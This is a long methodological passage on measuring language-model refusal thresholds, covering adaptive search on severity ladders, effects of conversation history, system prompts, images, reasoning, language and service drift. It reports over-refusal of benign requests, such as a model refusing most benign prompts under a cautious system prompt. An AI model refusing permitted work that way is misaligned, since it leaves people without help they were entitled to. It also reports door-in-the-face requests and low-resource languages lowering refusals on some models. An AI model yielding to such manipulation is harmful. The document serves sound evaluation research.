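Public refusal benchmarks often resemble the unfavourable cases. From a pool of 7,664 public prompts, Jordan was left with only 9 to 144 per model that had produced both refusals and answers. On XSTest, a well-known over-refusal test, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts. An adaptive method can't find informative prompts in a benchmark that has almost none, so a tester needs either a ladder that crosses the threshold or a way to search for new items, as Wang and colleagues did.

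The method of Kher and colleagues could find the threshold on a ladder by counting the rungs where the refusal rate is above 50%. But it treats every prompt as independent, so it would not use the order of the rungs. Even on a rung where every reply is the same, it needs four replies to establish with 95% confidence whether the rate is above or below 50%. If seven of a ladder's ten rungs are like this, they take 28 queries, most of which a staircase or the psi method would avoid. A method designed for ladders could therefore probably achieve larger savings than this one did on JailbreakBench.

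The method can also compare two models, such as an old and a new version. If each model gets its own adaptive test, the two tests use different prompts, which makes the difference in results hard to interpret. Kher and colleagues instead choose each prompt for its value to the comparison and send it to both models. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 replies per model, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with about 73% for the round-robin. Separate adaptive tests identified it 92% of the time, but they almost never gave the two models the same prompts.

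### A benchmark average is not a threshold

Most adaptive testing of language models aims to reproduce a benchmark score with fewer questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on approximating a full benchmark's score or ranking with less testing. For several widely used benchmarks, less than a fifth of the questions was enough.

Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS, two systems from 2025, use earlier models' results to estimate the difficulty of each question, then give a new model the questions most informative at its estimated ability. According to Wang and colleagues, Fluid Benchmarking used results from 102 models and cut the number of questions 50-fold on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

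A 50-fold saving looks far larger than anything a staircase can offer because it is measured against running every question. A random sample of 400 questions already estimates an average score to within about 5 percentage points, whether the benchmark has 4,000 questions or 40,000. A larger benchmark therefore makes the saving look larger without making the adaptive method any better, so the fair comparison is with a random sample of as many questions as the adaptive method uses.

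To estimate an average refusal rate, a tester needs prompts that represent the whole benchmark, including the easy ones that a threshold search tries to avoid. Once a staircase settles, it records about 50% refusals whether the model is strict or lenient, so the share of refusals can't be used to estimate the benchmark average. A tester who wants both measurements can fit a curve to the staircase data and average it over the rungs, but that relies on the curve being right at the ends, where the staircase collected little data.

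Ling and colleagues list some practical drawbacks that also apply to threshold searches. Choosing each question based on previous results takes longer than sending all the questions at once. Models that are asked different questions are also harder to compare, so testers should log every step. Adaptive testing saves fewer questions when two models perform similarly, and telling them apart can take almost the full benchmark.

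### One-bit threshold queries

Another line of work tests whether a model's hidden probabilities reach a given threshold. Suppose a model must answer a question with A or B, and the tester can see only the chosen letter. The tester wants to know whether the model gives A a probability of at least 80%. Some providers let users add a constant to a token's score before the model chooses, so the tester can subtract ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, from A's score and set the temperature to 0. The model then outputs A only if A's original probability was at least 80%, so each query returns one bit of information.

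Because the replies are nearly free of noise, plain bisection can locate the hidden probability for one question in a handful of queries. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester who only wants to know how well calibrated the model is overall can instead make one query per question, vary the cutoff across questions, and combine the results.

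Plaud and colleagues tested four open models on yes-or-no reading questions and on MMLU. One query per question was enough to recover over 98% of the improvement that a standard correction achieves with full access to the model's probabilities. Reconstructing each probability from repeated queries took five or six queries per question to do about as well. Estimates of calibration error converge more slowly, however. By the rates that Plaud and colleagues derive, halving the typical error of the estimate takes about 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times as many when the probabilities are visible.

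This method doesn't measure a refusal threshold, because its cutoff is a probability rather than a severity. It also needs a choice between two fixed labels, whereas a model can refuse in many ways. A tester could ask the model whether it would refuse, but that measures the model's prediction of its own behaviour, which Gondil found can differ from what it does. The advantage of querying many items once each, rather than a few items many times, still applies to refusal thresholds when the aim is a single number for the whole model.

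### A decisive comparison

A direct test of whether adaptive methods save queries on refusals would require only one ladder, several models, and the same query budget for each way of choosing requests.

The ladder should vary one property of a single task over ten rungs and pass the order check for every model. Gondil's five levels are too coarse for this. For each model, the tester collects 400 replies per rung, each to a different item in a fresh conversation, and labels them all with the same judge. That makes 4,000 replies per model, a third of the number needed for the full over-refusal set by Wang and colleagues.

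The tester uses a random half of the replies on each rung to estimate the reference curve. On a curve like the gentler one for the birthday jokes, with s = 0.8, the reference threshold would have a standard error of about 0.06 rungs. The tester uses the other half to replay searches. Whenever a method selects a rung, it receives a random unused reply from that rung, so the tester can run each method 1,000 times without new queries. The halves are kept separate because a method scored against its own data would look too accurate.

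The comparison should include four ways of spending 20, 40, 80 or 160 queries:

- an even grid over all ten rungs
- a grid that spends half its queries evenly and the rest on the three rungs that then look closest to the threshold
- a staircase that moves one rung at a time after a few larger steps
- the psi-marginal method with a flat prior on the threshold

The comparison includes the concentrated grid because an even grid is easy to beat. All four methods should use the same curve fit to estimate the threshold, so that any difference comes from the choice of requests. The main score is the error, in rungs, against the reference curve. The tester should also report how often a run misses by more than one rung, since a method can have a low average error and still occasionally miss badly.

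In theory, with s = 0.8 and 40 queries, the even grid should have a standard error of about 0.45 rungs, and no method can do better than about 0.25 without outside information. To match the even grid's accuracy with 160 queries, a settled staircase should need about 67 queries, and a perfect method would need 51. If tests show that psi-marginal doesn't clearly beat the staircase, the small remaining gap would hardly justify the extra work for a single threshold. If the concentrated grid does as well as either, most testers should use it, since they can send its queries in two batches.

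The choice of models matters as much as the choice of methods. At least one model should switch sharply from answering to refusing, and at least one should switch gradually. At least one should also often refuse harmless requests, because early replies from such a model are the most likely to send a staircase procedure in the wrong direction. Replays can't capture the effect of a provider changing the model during a test, so a few live runs of each method would be a useful check.

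## Do earlier requests in the conversation move the threshold?

The search methods described so far assume that every reply comes from one fixed curve. This is reasonable for cold requests, which are sent as the first message of a fresh conversation. Later in a conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier replies, which can change how it responds.

Suppose one user asks for the birthday jokes in order, starting with the gentle line about lateness, and the model writes every joke through rung 7 and refuses rung 8. Another user starts at rung 9 and works down, and the model refuses rungs 9 through 5 and writes rung 4. The threshold is about 7.5 on the way up and 4.5 on the way down. This is called hysteresis, which means that the threshold depends on whether severity was rising or falling beforehand. The threshold could also be higher on the way down.

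Hysteresis is easy to confuse with simple carry-over, where any earlier turns move the threshold by the same amount in both directions. Earlier messages can also change what the last request means. In one *DailySafe* (2026) example, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request is identical, but it is safe only for the lower vehicle. Across 60 such pairs, four models went along with the user's plan 3 to 17% of the time when the earlier message implied a risk, and 71 to 85% of the time when it didn't. The models were right to respond differently, because the user was in effect making a different request.

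### Rising and falling series in experiments on people

Psychologists met this problem in the method of limits, where the experimenter raises or lowers a stimulus step by step until the person's answer changes. In an example from CUNY's textbook chapter *Psychophysical Methods*, a person watching a light has an average threshold of 22 units when the brightness rises and 15 when it falls. The usual explanation is habituation, in which people keep giving the same answer out of habit after the stimulus has passed the true threshold in either direction. The opposite error is anticipation, in which people expect the change and switch too early. Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein, in *Psychophysical Methods*, describe the standard remedy of alternating rising and falling series and averaging their thresholds.

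However, a gap between the two directions can appear even if history doesn't matter. Herrick (1969), in *Psychophysical Methodology*, pointed out that chance alone puts the falling threshold above the rising one. A rising series stops at the first "yes", and every step below the threshold is another opportunity for an early one. Likewise, a falling series can stop early at a "no" above the threshold.

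The effect is large on the gentler birthday-joke curve, whose threshold is rung 6. If every request is cold, so that history can't matter, a series that climbs from rung 1 until the first refusal gives an average estimate of 5.2, and one that descends from rung 10 until the first answer gives 6.9. A tester might mistake this 1.7-rung gap for anticipation, even though the model had no memory of the earlier requests. A test for the effect of history therefore has to compare refusal rates on the same request after different histories, not the points where each series first switches.

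### Jordan's experiment

Jordan made this kind of comparison to test whether the door-in-the-face technique works on language models. In this technique, which social psychologists have studied in people since the 1970s, someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for less.

Each of Jordan's 60 items asks for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about known problems. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. Nine models received each smaller request ten times in each of four conditions:

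- cold
- after the larger version of the same request, which the models usually declined
- after a harmless factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer
- after the larger version of a request on an unrelated subject

The models' own replies stayed in the conversation. A final reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as compliant.

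| Model | Cold | After larger request | After answered question | After unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | 11.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
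| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 35.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The last column comes from a separate set of conversations, in which the cold rates were within about 2 points of those shown.

After the larger request, compliance rose by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also rose on three other Claude models and fell on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar compliance rates without an earlier request, so testing them that way would not have predicted these opposite changes. On 29 of the 60 items, the same larger request made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely.

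The unrelated refusals help separate the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of asking for less. After refusing an unrelated request, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 were more willing to comply, five models were clearly less willing, and the other two showed no clear change. All nine models complied more often when the refused request was a larger version of the current one than when it was unrelated, although the difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.7 points. Asking for less of the same thing therefore seems to help at least a little on every model.

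The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. A tester who opened every conversation with a friendly factual question would therefore have measured the models as stricter. Using that condition as the baseline would also have changed the conclusion about the larger request for five of the nine models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have appeared slightly more compliant after a refusal (1.7%) than after the harmless question (0.7%).

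### How far the results reach

Opus 5's 65.8% figure overstates the effect of a refusal, because the model cleanly refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time. After a clean refusal, it complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time. In the other conversations, where it had often already given some or all of the ranking, it complied at least 97% of the time. These conversations account for about 41 of the 65.8 points. When Jordan kept only the clean refusals and compared each item with its own cold rate, the gain was still 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting. This suggests the effect is real, but selecting conversations by how the model behaved in them can also introduce bias.

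All 60 items also follow one template, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Two coders read examples of the model's cold refusals. For 53 of the 60 items, they agreed that it had declined because it would be guessing, and they did not agree for any item that it had declined because the request was wrong. The experiment may therefore provide little evidence about refusals based on harm.

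Jordan's test on public benchmarks gives some reason to doubt that the gains extend to such refusals. Six models received requests that they had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply after refusing a larger version of the request. Compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, with a 95% interval from −33 to +7, based on 30 items and one reply in each condition. The drop in compliance after a harmless question did not recur either. Unrelated refusals again lowered compliance on every model with at least 20 items, including Opus 5.

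Jordan's main experiment tests for hysteresis in only one direction, because severity falls but never rises. The harmless question is not a milder version of the final request, so it can't serve as a lower step on the same severity scale.

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cybersecurity questions after prepared histories in which the assistant appeared to have already accepted or refused the same request. On 50 ambiguous questions, the models complied 75.3% of the time without any history, 57.8% after apparent refusals and 81.0% after apparent acceptances. They still answered 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests after apparent refusals, so the effect was mostly on requests near the threshold. A model that tends to repeat its last decision would have a higher threshold when requests become more severe than when they become less severe,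 a pattern psychologists call habituation. But Yang and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, and the models might respond differently to their own replies. The severity of the request also stayed the same throughout, so the study still doesn't test the effect of raising or lowering it.

### An adaptive search inside one conversation

If a search runs inside a single conversation, each reply both measures the curve and moves it. A simple way to describe this is to add two history terms to the logistic curve:

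log-odds of refusal = (x − a)/s + β_R·R + β_A·A

R is 1 if the model's previous reply was a refusal, A is 1 if it was an answer, and both are 0 for a cold request. The threshold is a for a cold request, a − sβ_R after a refusal, and a − sβ_A after an answer. If the two β values are equal but not zero, there is carry-over without hysteresis. If they differ, a falling series gives a different threshold from a rising one, because most replies in a falling series are refusals and most in a rising series are answers.

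On this scale, the change from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5 corresponds to a β_R of about −1.5, and the change from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to a β_R of about +2.9. With s = 0.8, a refusal would raise Opus 5's threshold by 1.2 rungs and lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.4. Jordan's items are not a severity ladder, so these numbers only illustrate plausible sizes.

Suppose two models both have a cold threshold at rung 6, refusals shift their thresholds by these amounts, and answers have no effect. A one-rung staircase run within a conversation then settles halfway between the threshold after an answer and the threshold after a refusal.

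| | All requests cold | Refusals raise the threshold by 1.2 | Refusals lower the threshold by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rung | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Trials that are reversals | 62% | 76% | 35% |
| Trials needed for 12 reversals | 19 | 16 | 34 |
| Scale s fitted to the replies | 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 2 |

The tester would report thresholds 1.8 rungs apart for two models that behave identically in fresh conversations. The first model's staircase would also look more reliable than one run in fresh conversations, because it reverses direction more often and fits a steeper curve. Its stated error margin would therefore be too small, and its average would be 0.6 rungs too high. Bayesian methods have the same weakness because they also assume that replies are independent.

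Plain bisection is affected too. If the second model refuses the first query, the search moves to a lower rung, where the model is now much more likely to refuse again, so the search would keep moving down the ladder.

### Studies where history and content changed together

Other studies describe refusals building up over a conversation, but they can't separate the effect of history from the effect of what the user was asking by then.

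Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, coded an 86-turn session with one unnamed commercial model. The model mostly gave ordinary answers until about turn 30, then refused more often as questions about its own provider accumulated. Lee makes no causal claim, and more questions on a topic the model tends to refuse would produce the same pattern without any effect of history. Lee also chose the material partly because earlier refusals seemed to reinforce later ones, so the material can't show how common such reinforcement is. A fitted curve of hidden "pressure" rises smoothly over the session, but the fitting method assumes gradual change, so the smoothness isn't independent evidence that the change was gradual.

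The evidence on abuse is more systematic. For *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 384 conversations in which a user with a harmless task went from neutral to persistently abusive over five turns. They counted replies in which the model said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. There were none in the first three turns, 4 in the fourth and 62 in the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 24 of those 62, and four of the eight models gave none.

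The fifth message was both the latest and the most abusive, so the model may have been reacting to that message alone. In a smaller comparison, users stayed frustrated but made no personal insults. Only 1 of those 64 conversations ended this way, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. This suggests that repeated frustration isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the earlier abuse mattered. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design. A simple test would be to send the fifth message at the start of a new conversation, with the task included.

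### Testing for hysteresis and removing its effects

Cold requests should remain the default, because they avoid the problem altogether.

A tester who wants to know whether history matters can fix the final request and vary what comes before it. For the birthday jokes, the final request could be one of 50 differently worded jokes from rung 6, each sent in four conditions:

- cold
- after requests from rungs 4 and 5
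- after requests from rungs 8 and 7
- after two harmless requests on an unrelated subject

The difference between the second and third conditions measures hysteresis. The fourth condition, which Jordan's design lacks, measures how much of any change comes merely from having earlier turns. The judge should see only the final request and reply, as Jordan's judges did. The tester should keep every conversation in the main comparison, including those where the model unexpectedly answered at rung 8.

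This takes 500 messages, because three of the conditions need three messages each. With the gentler curve, it would detect a gap of one rung between the rising and falling thresholds roughly four times in five. Here too, new items reduce the margin of error more than repeats do. For Opus 5, Jordan calculates that with 60 items, going from one reply per item to ten would narrow the margin only from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With 10 items and ten replies each, it would be 19.4 points.

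The histories must not reveal anything that would justify treating the final request differently. At rung 10 the user states an intention to hurt, which gives the model good reason to be more careful with a milder joke afterward, so the falling history should start below that rung.

If several trials have to share a conversation, for example because the product can't be tested any other way, the tester should send the rungs in random order. Tan and Pizlo (2005), in *Classical Psychophysical Methods (cont.)*, recommend this for people because the bias in the method of limits comes from knowing which way the stimulus is changing. With a language model, random order keeps the severity of earlier requests from rising or falling with that of the current one. Earlier requests still affect later replies, though, and the threshold is an average over different histories. Interleaving two staircases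 has the same limitation, since all the earlier replies remain in the model's context.

The history terms β_R and β_A can correct for part of this if the data include some cold trials and the order is random. In an ordinary staircase, a refusal always leads to a lower rung, so the effect of the refusal is hard to separate from the effect of severity. The fit also needs a term for the subject, because if all the jokes in a conversation are about a subject on which the model is strict, one refusal will tend to follow another even without any effect of history. Each model should have its own history terms, because when Jordan pooled the nine models to estimate the effect of the harmless question, its size differed between them far more than chance would explain.

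### When the threshold within a conversation is what matters

People often continue after a refusal, so a cold threshold can miss much of what they experience. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated users whose first question sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. The first replies from 14 models gave these users 11 to 38% of the information they needed. Over whole conversations, users got 37 to 75% when they explained their purpose, and 15 to 50% when they only objected, reworded the question or made small talk. Some of the improvement comes from counting information from every turn, but explanations helped much more than extra turns alone. Two models with the same cold threshold could differ greatly in how well they respond to an explanation.

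A model's safety behavior can drift in either direction over a long conversation, depending on the conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character refused more unsafe requests as the dialogue went on, and in some dialogues they also refused more of the harmless requests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe replies became less common over time under persistent adversarial pressure.

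To measure the threshold at a chosen point in a conversation, a tester can save the conversation up to that point, start every trial from a fresh copy, and add one request from the ladder. Earlier trials then can't affect later ones, so a staircase or Bayesian search works as it does with cold requests. The resulting threshold applies to that particular history, so the tester should publish the history with it. Testing several histories of the same kind would show whether the result depends on the wording of one conversation. Each history needs its own search, so testing five at 40 queries each takes 200 queries.

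## What else in the context moves the threshold?

A refusal threshold depends on the context as well as the model. Even when a request is cold, meaning that it has no earlier turns, an operator can add a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and a user can attach an image or a long text. The user may also write in another language, the model may reason before it answers, and the provider may put filters around the model.

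### A shift or a change in slope

A new context can shift the refusal curve along the ladder, change its steepness, or both. With a ladder, the tester can fit the threshold a and the scale s separately in each context. Most studies of context have only a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones, so they report the criterion c and the sensitivity d' instead.

In the simple case where each pile sits on one rung, shifting the threshold without changing the slope changes c but not d'. A gentler slope lowers d' and usually changes c too. The ratio c/d' is therefore a better guide than c alone to how far the threshold moved, because s cancels.

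Either kind of change is visible only near the threshold. If a context lowers the threshold of the gentler birthday-joke curve by one rung, refusals rise from 23% to 49% at rung 5 but only from 95% to 96% at rung 10. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, allows for this by fitting one number for how far the wording shifts a model's answers and another for how sharply they change. Otherwise a model can look robust just because few test questions are near the point where its answer flips.

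### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of detail and three wordings per level.

All 13 models had a lower c under the "refuse" prompts (0.30 on average) than under the "answer" prompts (0.55). At a d' of 2.4, a model with a c of 0.30 refuses 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while a model with a c of 0.55 refuses 74% and 4%. Sensitivity changed less consistently. Average d' was 2.46 under the "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models. These prompts therefore mainly shifted the curve.

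More detailed prompts also made models stricter. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 when explicit prompts included a fallback rule, while d' barely changed. But the detailed prompts also mention refusal more often, so the extra strictness may come from that wording rather than from clearer instructions. In the "answer" family, for example, the vague versions don't mention refusal at all, while one of the fallback versions tells the model to refuse clearly harmful requests.

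The labels are a weakness too. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies from the frontier models. Most disagreements involved replies that offered safe help, which the study counts as non-refusals.

Weidener and colleagues found much larger effects in a side experiment with 36 of their protein-design prompts. When the system prompt told Amazon Nova Pro to refuse if in doubt, its refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. Two thirds of the prompts were borderline or dual-use, so even if the model refused all of those, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. The instruction moved its threshold from above the top tier to below the bottom one.

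The overall refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by only 5.6 and 6.7 points across the four system prompts tested, which Weidener and colleagues read as stability. But all of that variation came from the benign third of the test prompts, where Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, so the small overall range hides a real change there. Both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four system prompts, so none of the four raised the threshold past those tiers.

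### A blank image

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding a blank white image to a request changes whether models refuse it. They sent 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones to 17 open vision-language models, once with the image and once as text alone. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be switched on or off, which makes 22 settings.

The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In 14 settings, refusals clearly changed on both piles, always in the same direction. The table shows four settings, with the value for text alone before each arrow and the value with the blank image after it.

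| Setting | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.52 → −1.25 | 1.53 → 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | 0.25 → 1.10 | 1.11 → 1.12 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | 0.92 → 1.21 | 1.76 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4% → 71.1% | 98.6% → 98.9% | −1.54 → −1.42 | 1.29 → 1.72 |

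LLaVA's threshold shifted with almost no change in sensitivity. Pixtral also lost sensitivity, so the change in c understates how far its threshold moved. Measured by c/d', Pixtral's threshold rose by 0.68 of the gap between the piles, nearly as much as LLaVA's 0.76, although its c changed only a third as much. With just two piles, we can't tell whether Pixtral's curve became less steep or its lapse rate rose. Across all 22 settings, d' clearly fell in eight, clearly rose in three and showed no clear change in eleven.

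In four of the five settings without a clear change in c, refusals of harmless requests did change clearly. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, refused far fewer harmless requests with the image. When a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, a few replies can change z(H) a lot, which widens the margin of error on c. The count of 17 may therefore be too low.

The controls suggest that the presence of an image matters more than what it shows. A photograph had much the same effect as the white canvas, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings, and using twenty different photographs gave 0.93. Zhang and colleagues tried neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image. Of the 15 settings in this comparison where the image had a clear effect, the filler had a much smaller effect in nine and the opposite effect in two. In the other four, it moved c about as far as the image or further, so length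 alone could explain the change there.

The result doesn't depend much on the judge. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of 85,927 replies, and 18 settings showed clear changes under it. All 16 settings with clear changes under both judges changed in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 15 settings with a clear effect, the change in c differed by at most 0.08.

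In most settings the image came after the request. These models process text from left to right, so the image could not have altered how they encoded the request. When Zhang and colleagues blocked later positions from reading the image, the effect disappeared or shrank in four of five models. The researchers don't know why some models become stricter and others looser. They tested only open models, with English requests from one benchmark, so the size of the effect on commercial services is unknown.

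### Added length and reasoning

Neutral text can move the threshold even without an image. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues put a long, repetitive passage before each request. This changed c by more than 0.25 in ten of the 22 settings, making eight stricter and two looser. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 29.6%, and its d' fell from 2.42 to 1.85. A tester who adds long instructions or background to every request may also be measuring the effect of the added text.

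The five models with a switchable reasoning mode also allow a comparison between reasoning off and on, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. The table gives these models' results on text alone, with reasoning off before each arrow and on after it.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9% → 12.9% | 79.8% → 77.1% | 0.01 → 0.19 | 1.68 → 1.88 |
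| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% → 3.5% | 95.4% → 76.8% | −0.60 → 0.54 | 2.16 → 2.54 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.6% → 22.9% | 93.9% → 90.7% | −0.69 → −0.29 | 1.70 → 2.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% → 57.6% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −1.77 → −0.97 | 1.25 → 1.59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% → 40.9% | 98.6% → 92.7% | −1.54 → −0.61 | 1.29 → 1.67 |

With reasoning on, all five models refused less and separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat better. The gain in d' is less certain for the Qwen models because they refused nearly all harmful requests with reasoning off. InternVL's c changed by 1.14, more than the blank image changed c for any model.

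Context effects don't simply add up, either. The blank image made InternVL looser with reasoning off and stricter with it on.

### Language

*LSR* (2026), a benchmark of West African languages, measures how much a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls when the same requests are in one of those languages instead of English. It divides the refusal rate in that language by the rate in English and subtracts the result from 1. Igala, a Nigerian language, scored 0.55, which means the refusal rate in Igala was less than half the rate in English.

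*LSR* uses only harmful requests, so it can't distinguish a shift in the threshold from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in English, but only 40% of harmful requests in a second language. If it still refuses 10% of harmless requests in that language, d' has fallen from 2.6 to 1.0, so the model is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses only 0.2% of them, d' is unchanged and the threshold has moved. Adding a matched set of harmless requests would let the tester tell these cases apart, though the tester would also have to check that the model understands the language.

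### How far a graded test of tool use carries over

The threshold can move while the slope stays about the same. The clearest example of measuring the two separately is FLIPACT, the test of tool-use decisions in which Dong and colleagues scored the evidence by a fixed rule. They steered the internal activity of four models towards acting, then trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate the steered model. In Qwen3-8B, the threshold moved from +2.33 to −2.11 on the seven-point scale, while the slope went only from 0.47 to 0.55, which is within the margin of error.

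Two findings limit how far these results apply to refusals. First, models responded to whether a tool would help but hardly at all to how much it would help, so a step function fitted their answers as well as a smooth curve did. A refusal ladder could have the same problem if the model responds to one feature of the requests and not to finer differences in severity. Second, some models' apparent reluctance to act was partly a preference for the word "no". Ordinary refusals have no fixed answer word, but this preference would again affect the results if a tester asked models whether they would refuse.

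Third, a model's crossing point on FLIPACT did not consistently predict its criterion on other benchmarks. On one tool-calling test, the correlation was −0.01. Changes in the criterion transferred much better, moving towards acting after the training in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that Dong and colleagues scored. None of those benchmarks tests refusal of harmful requests. FLIPACT is therefore a good template for measuring how context changes refusals, but its scores can't be used as refusal thresholds.

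### The access route

Weidener and colleagues found that refusal varied much more with the provider than with the provider's home region. After they controlled for task and risk tier, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for the Claude models as for the others, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 78 after allowing for similarity among replies from the same model. With odds 21 times as high, the Claude models would refuse a prompt 70% of the time if the other models refused it 10% of the time.

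They attribute the effect to Anthropic's whole access path, which includes the model and any filters and hidden instructions. Part of their evidence is that nearly all the Claude refusals shared the "safety policy" reason. But their coding rule automatically assigns that reason to any reply that a content filter blocks. Filters produced most of the Claude refusals in the side experiment on system prompts, so the shared reason may largely reflect the rule. Stronger evidence comes from their 15 openly harmful control prompts, where every Claude refusal came from a filter.

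To separate the model's effect from the service's, a tester would send the same requests to the same model through two services, though the two might not be running identical versions. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that providers may quietly serve compressed or retrained versions under the original name, which can weaken safety. For open models, their test compares the service's replies with those of a copy the tester runs locally.

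### Drift in hosted models

A service can also change between two queries. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked hosted models' next-token probabilities and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints from seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. One provider, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly but would not give details. The system prompt can change too, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes, so the context may differ even when the model version is the same.

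Those methods show that something has changed, but not whether refusals have. Dai, Lurie and colleagues tracked refusals directly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) by asking models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Overall refusal rates in the study were only 1.2 to 3.9%, so the average could easily hide a change in one topic.

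Drift during a test can also make a sharp threshold look gradual. If a model switched sharply at rung 5 in the first half of the test and at rung 7 in the second, the pooled refusal rate at rung 6 would be near 50%, and the tester would report rung 6 as the threshold even though it wasn't the threshold in either half.

### Holding the context fixed

The simplest protection is to keep everything around the request the same and publish it, including the system prompt, attachments, language, reasoning setting, token limit and access route. The tester should use a dated model identifier where the provider offers one, and record the time of every query and any stop reason. Huang likewise treats the model version, request settings and serving date as part of the system being measured.

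A tester can detect drift with anchor requests, which are fixed items sent without any lead-up at the start of a test, at intervals and at the end. Testers usually learn more from new items than from repeats, but repeats are better for detecting drift because each item serves as its own control.

Suppose a model's two replies to the same item get the same label 87% of the time, as in the earlier example with widely varying thresholds. If the tester sends 100 anchors near the threshold twice, about 13 labels will change even without drift, in roughly equal numbers each way. The difference in refusal rate between the two runs has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 7.1 points if each run used a different set of 100 items.

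If seven anchors change to refusals and six to answers, the refusal rate has risen by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −6 to +8. On that curve, an 8-point rise corresponds to a shift of about a fifth of a rung, so the threshold could still have drifted by that much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting such a bound whenever a test finds no change. The anchors should cover every topic in the test, because an overall score can miss a change confined to one topic.

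To measure the effect of context, the tester should send the same items in each context, with all the queries in random order so that any drift affects the contexts alike. The items should come from rungs on both sides of the threshold so that the tester can also detect a change in slope. If two factors might interact, as reasoning and the image did for InternVL, the tester needs to include all four combinations.

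## How much uncertainty should a reported threshold carry?

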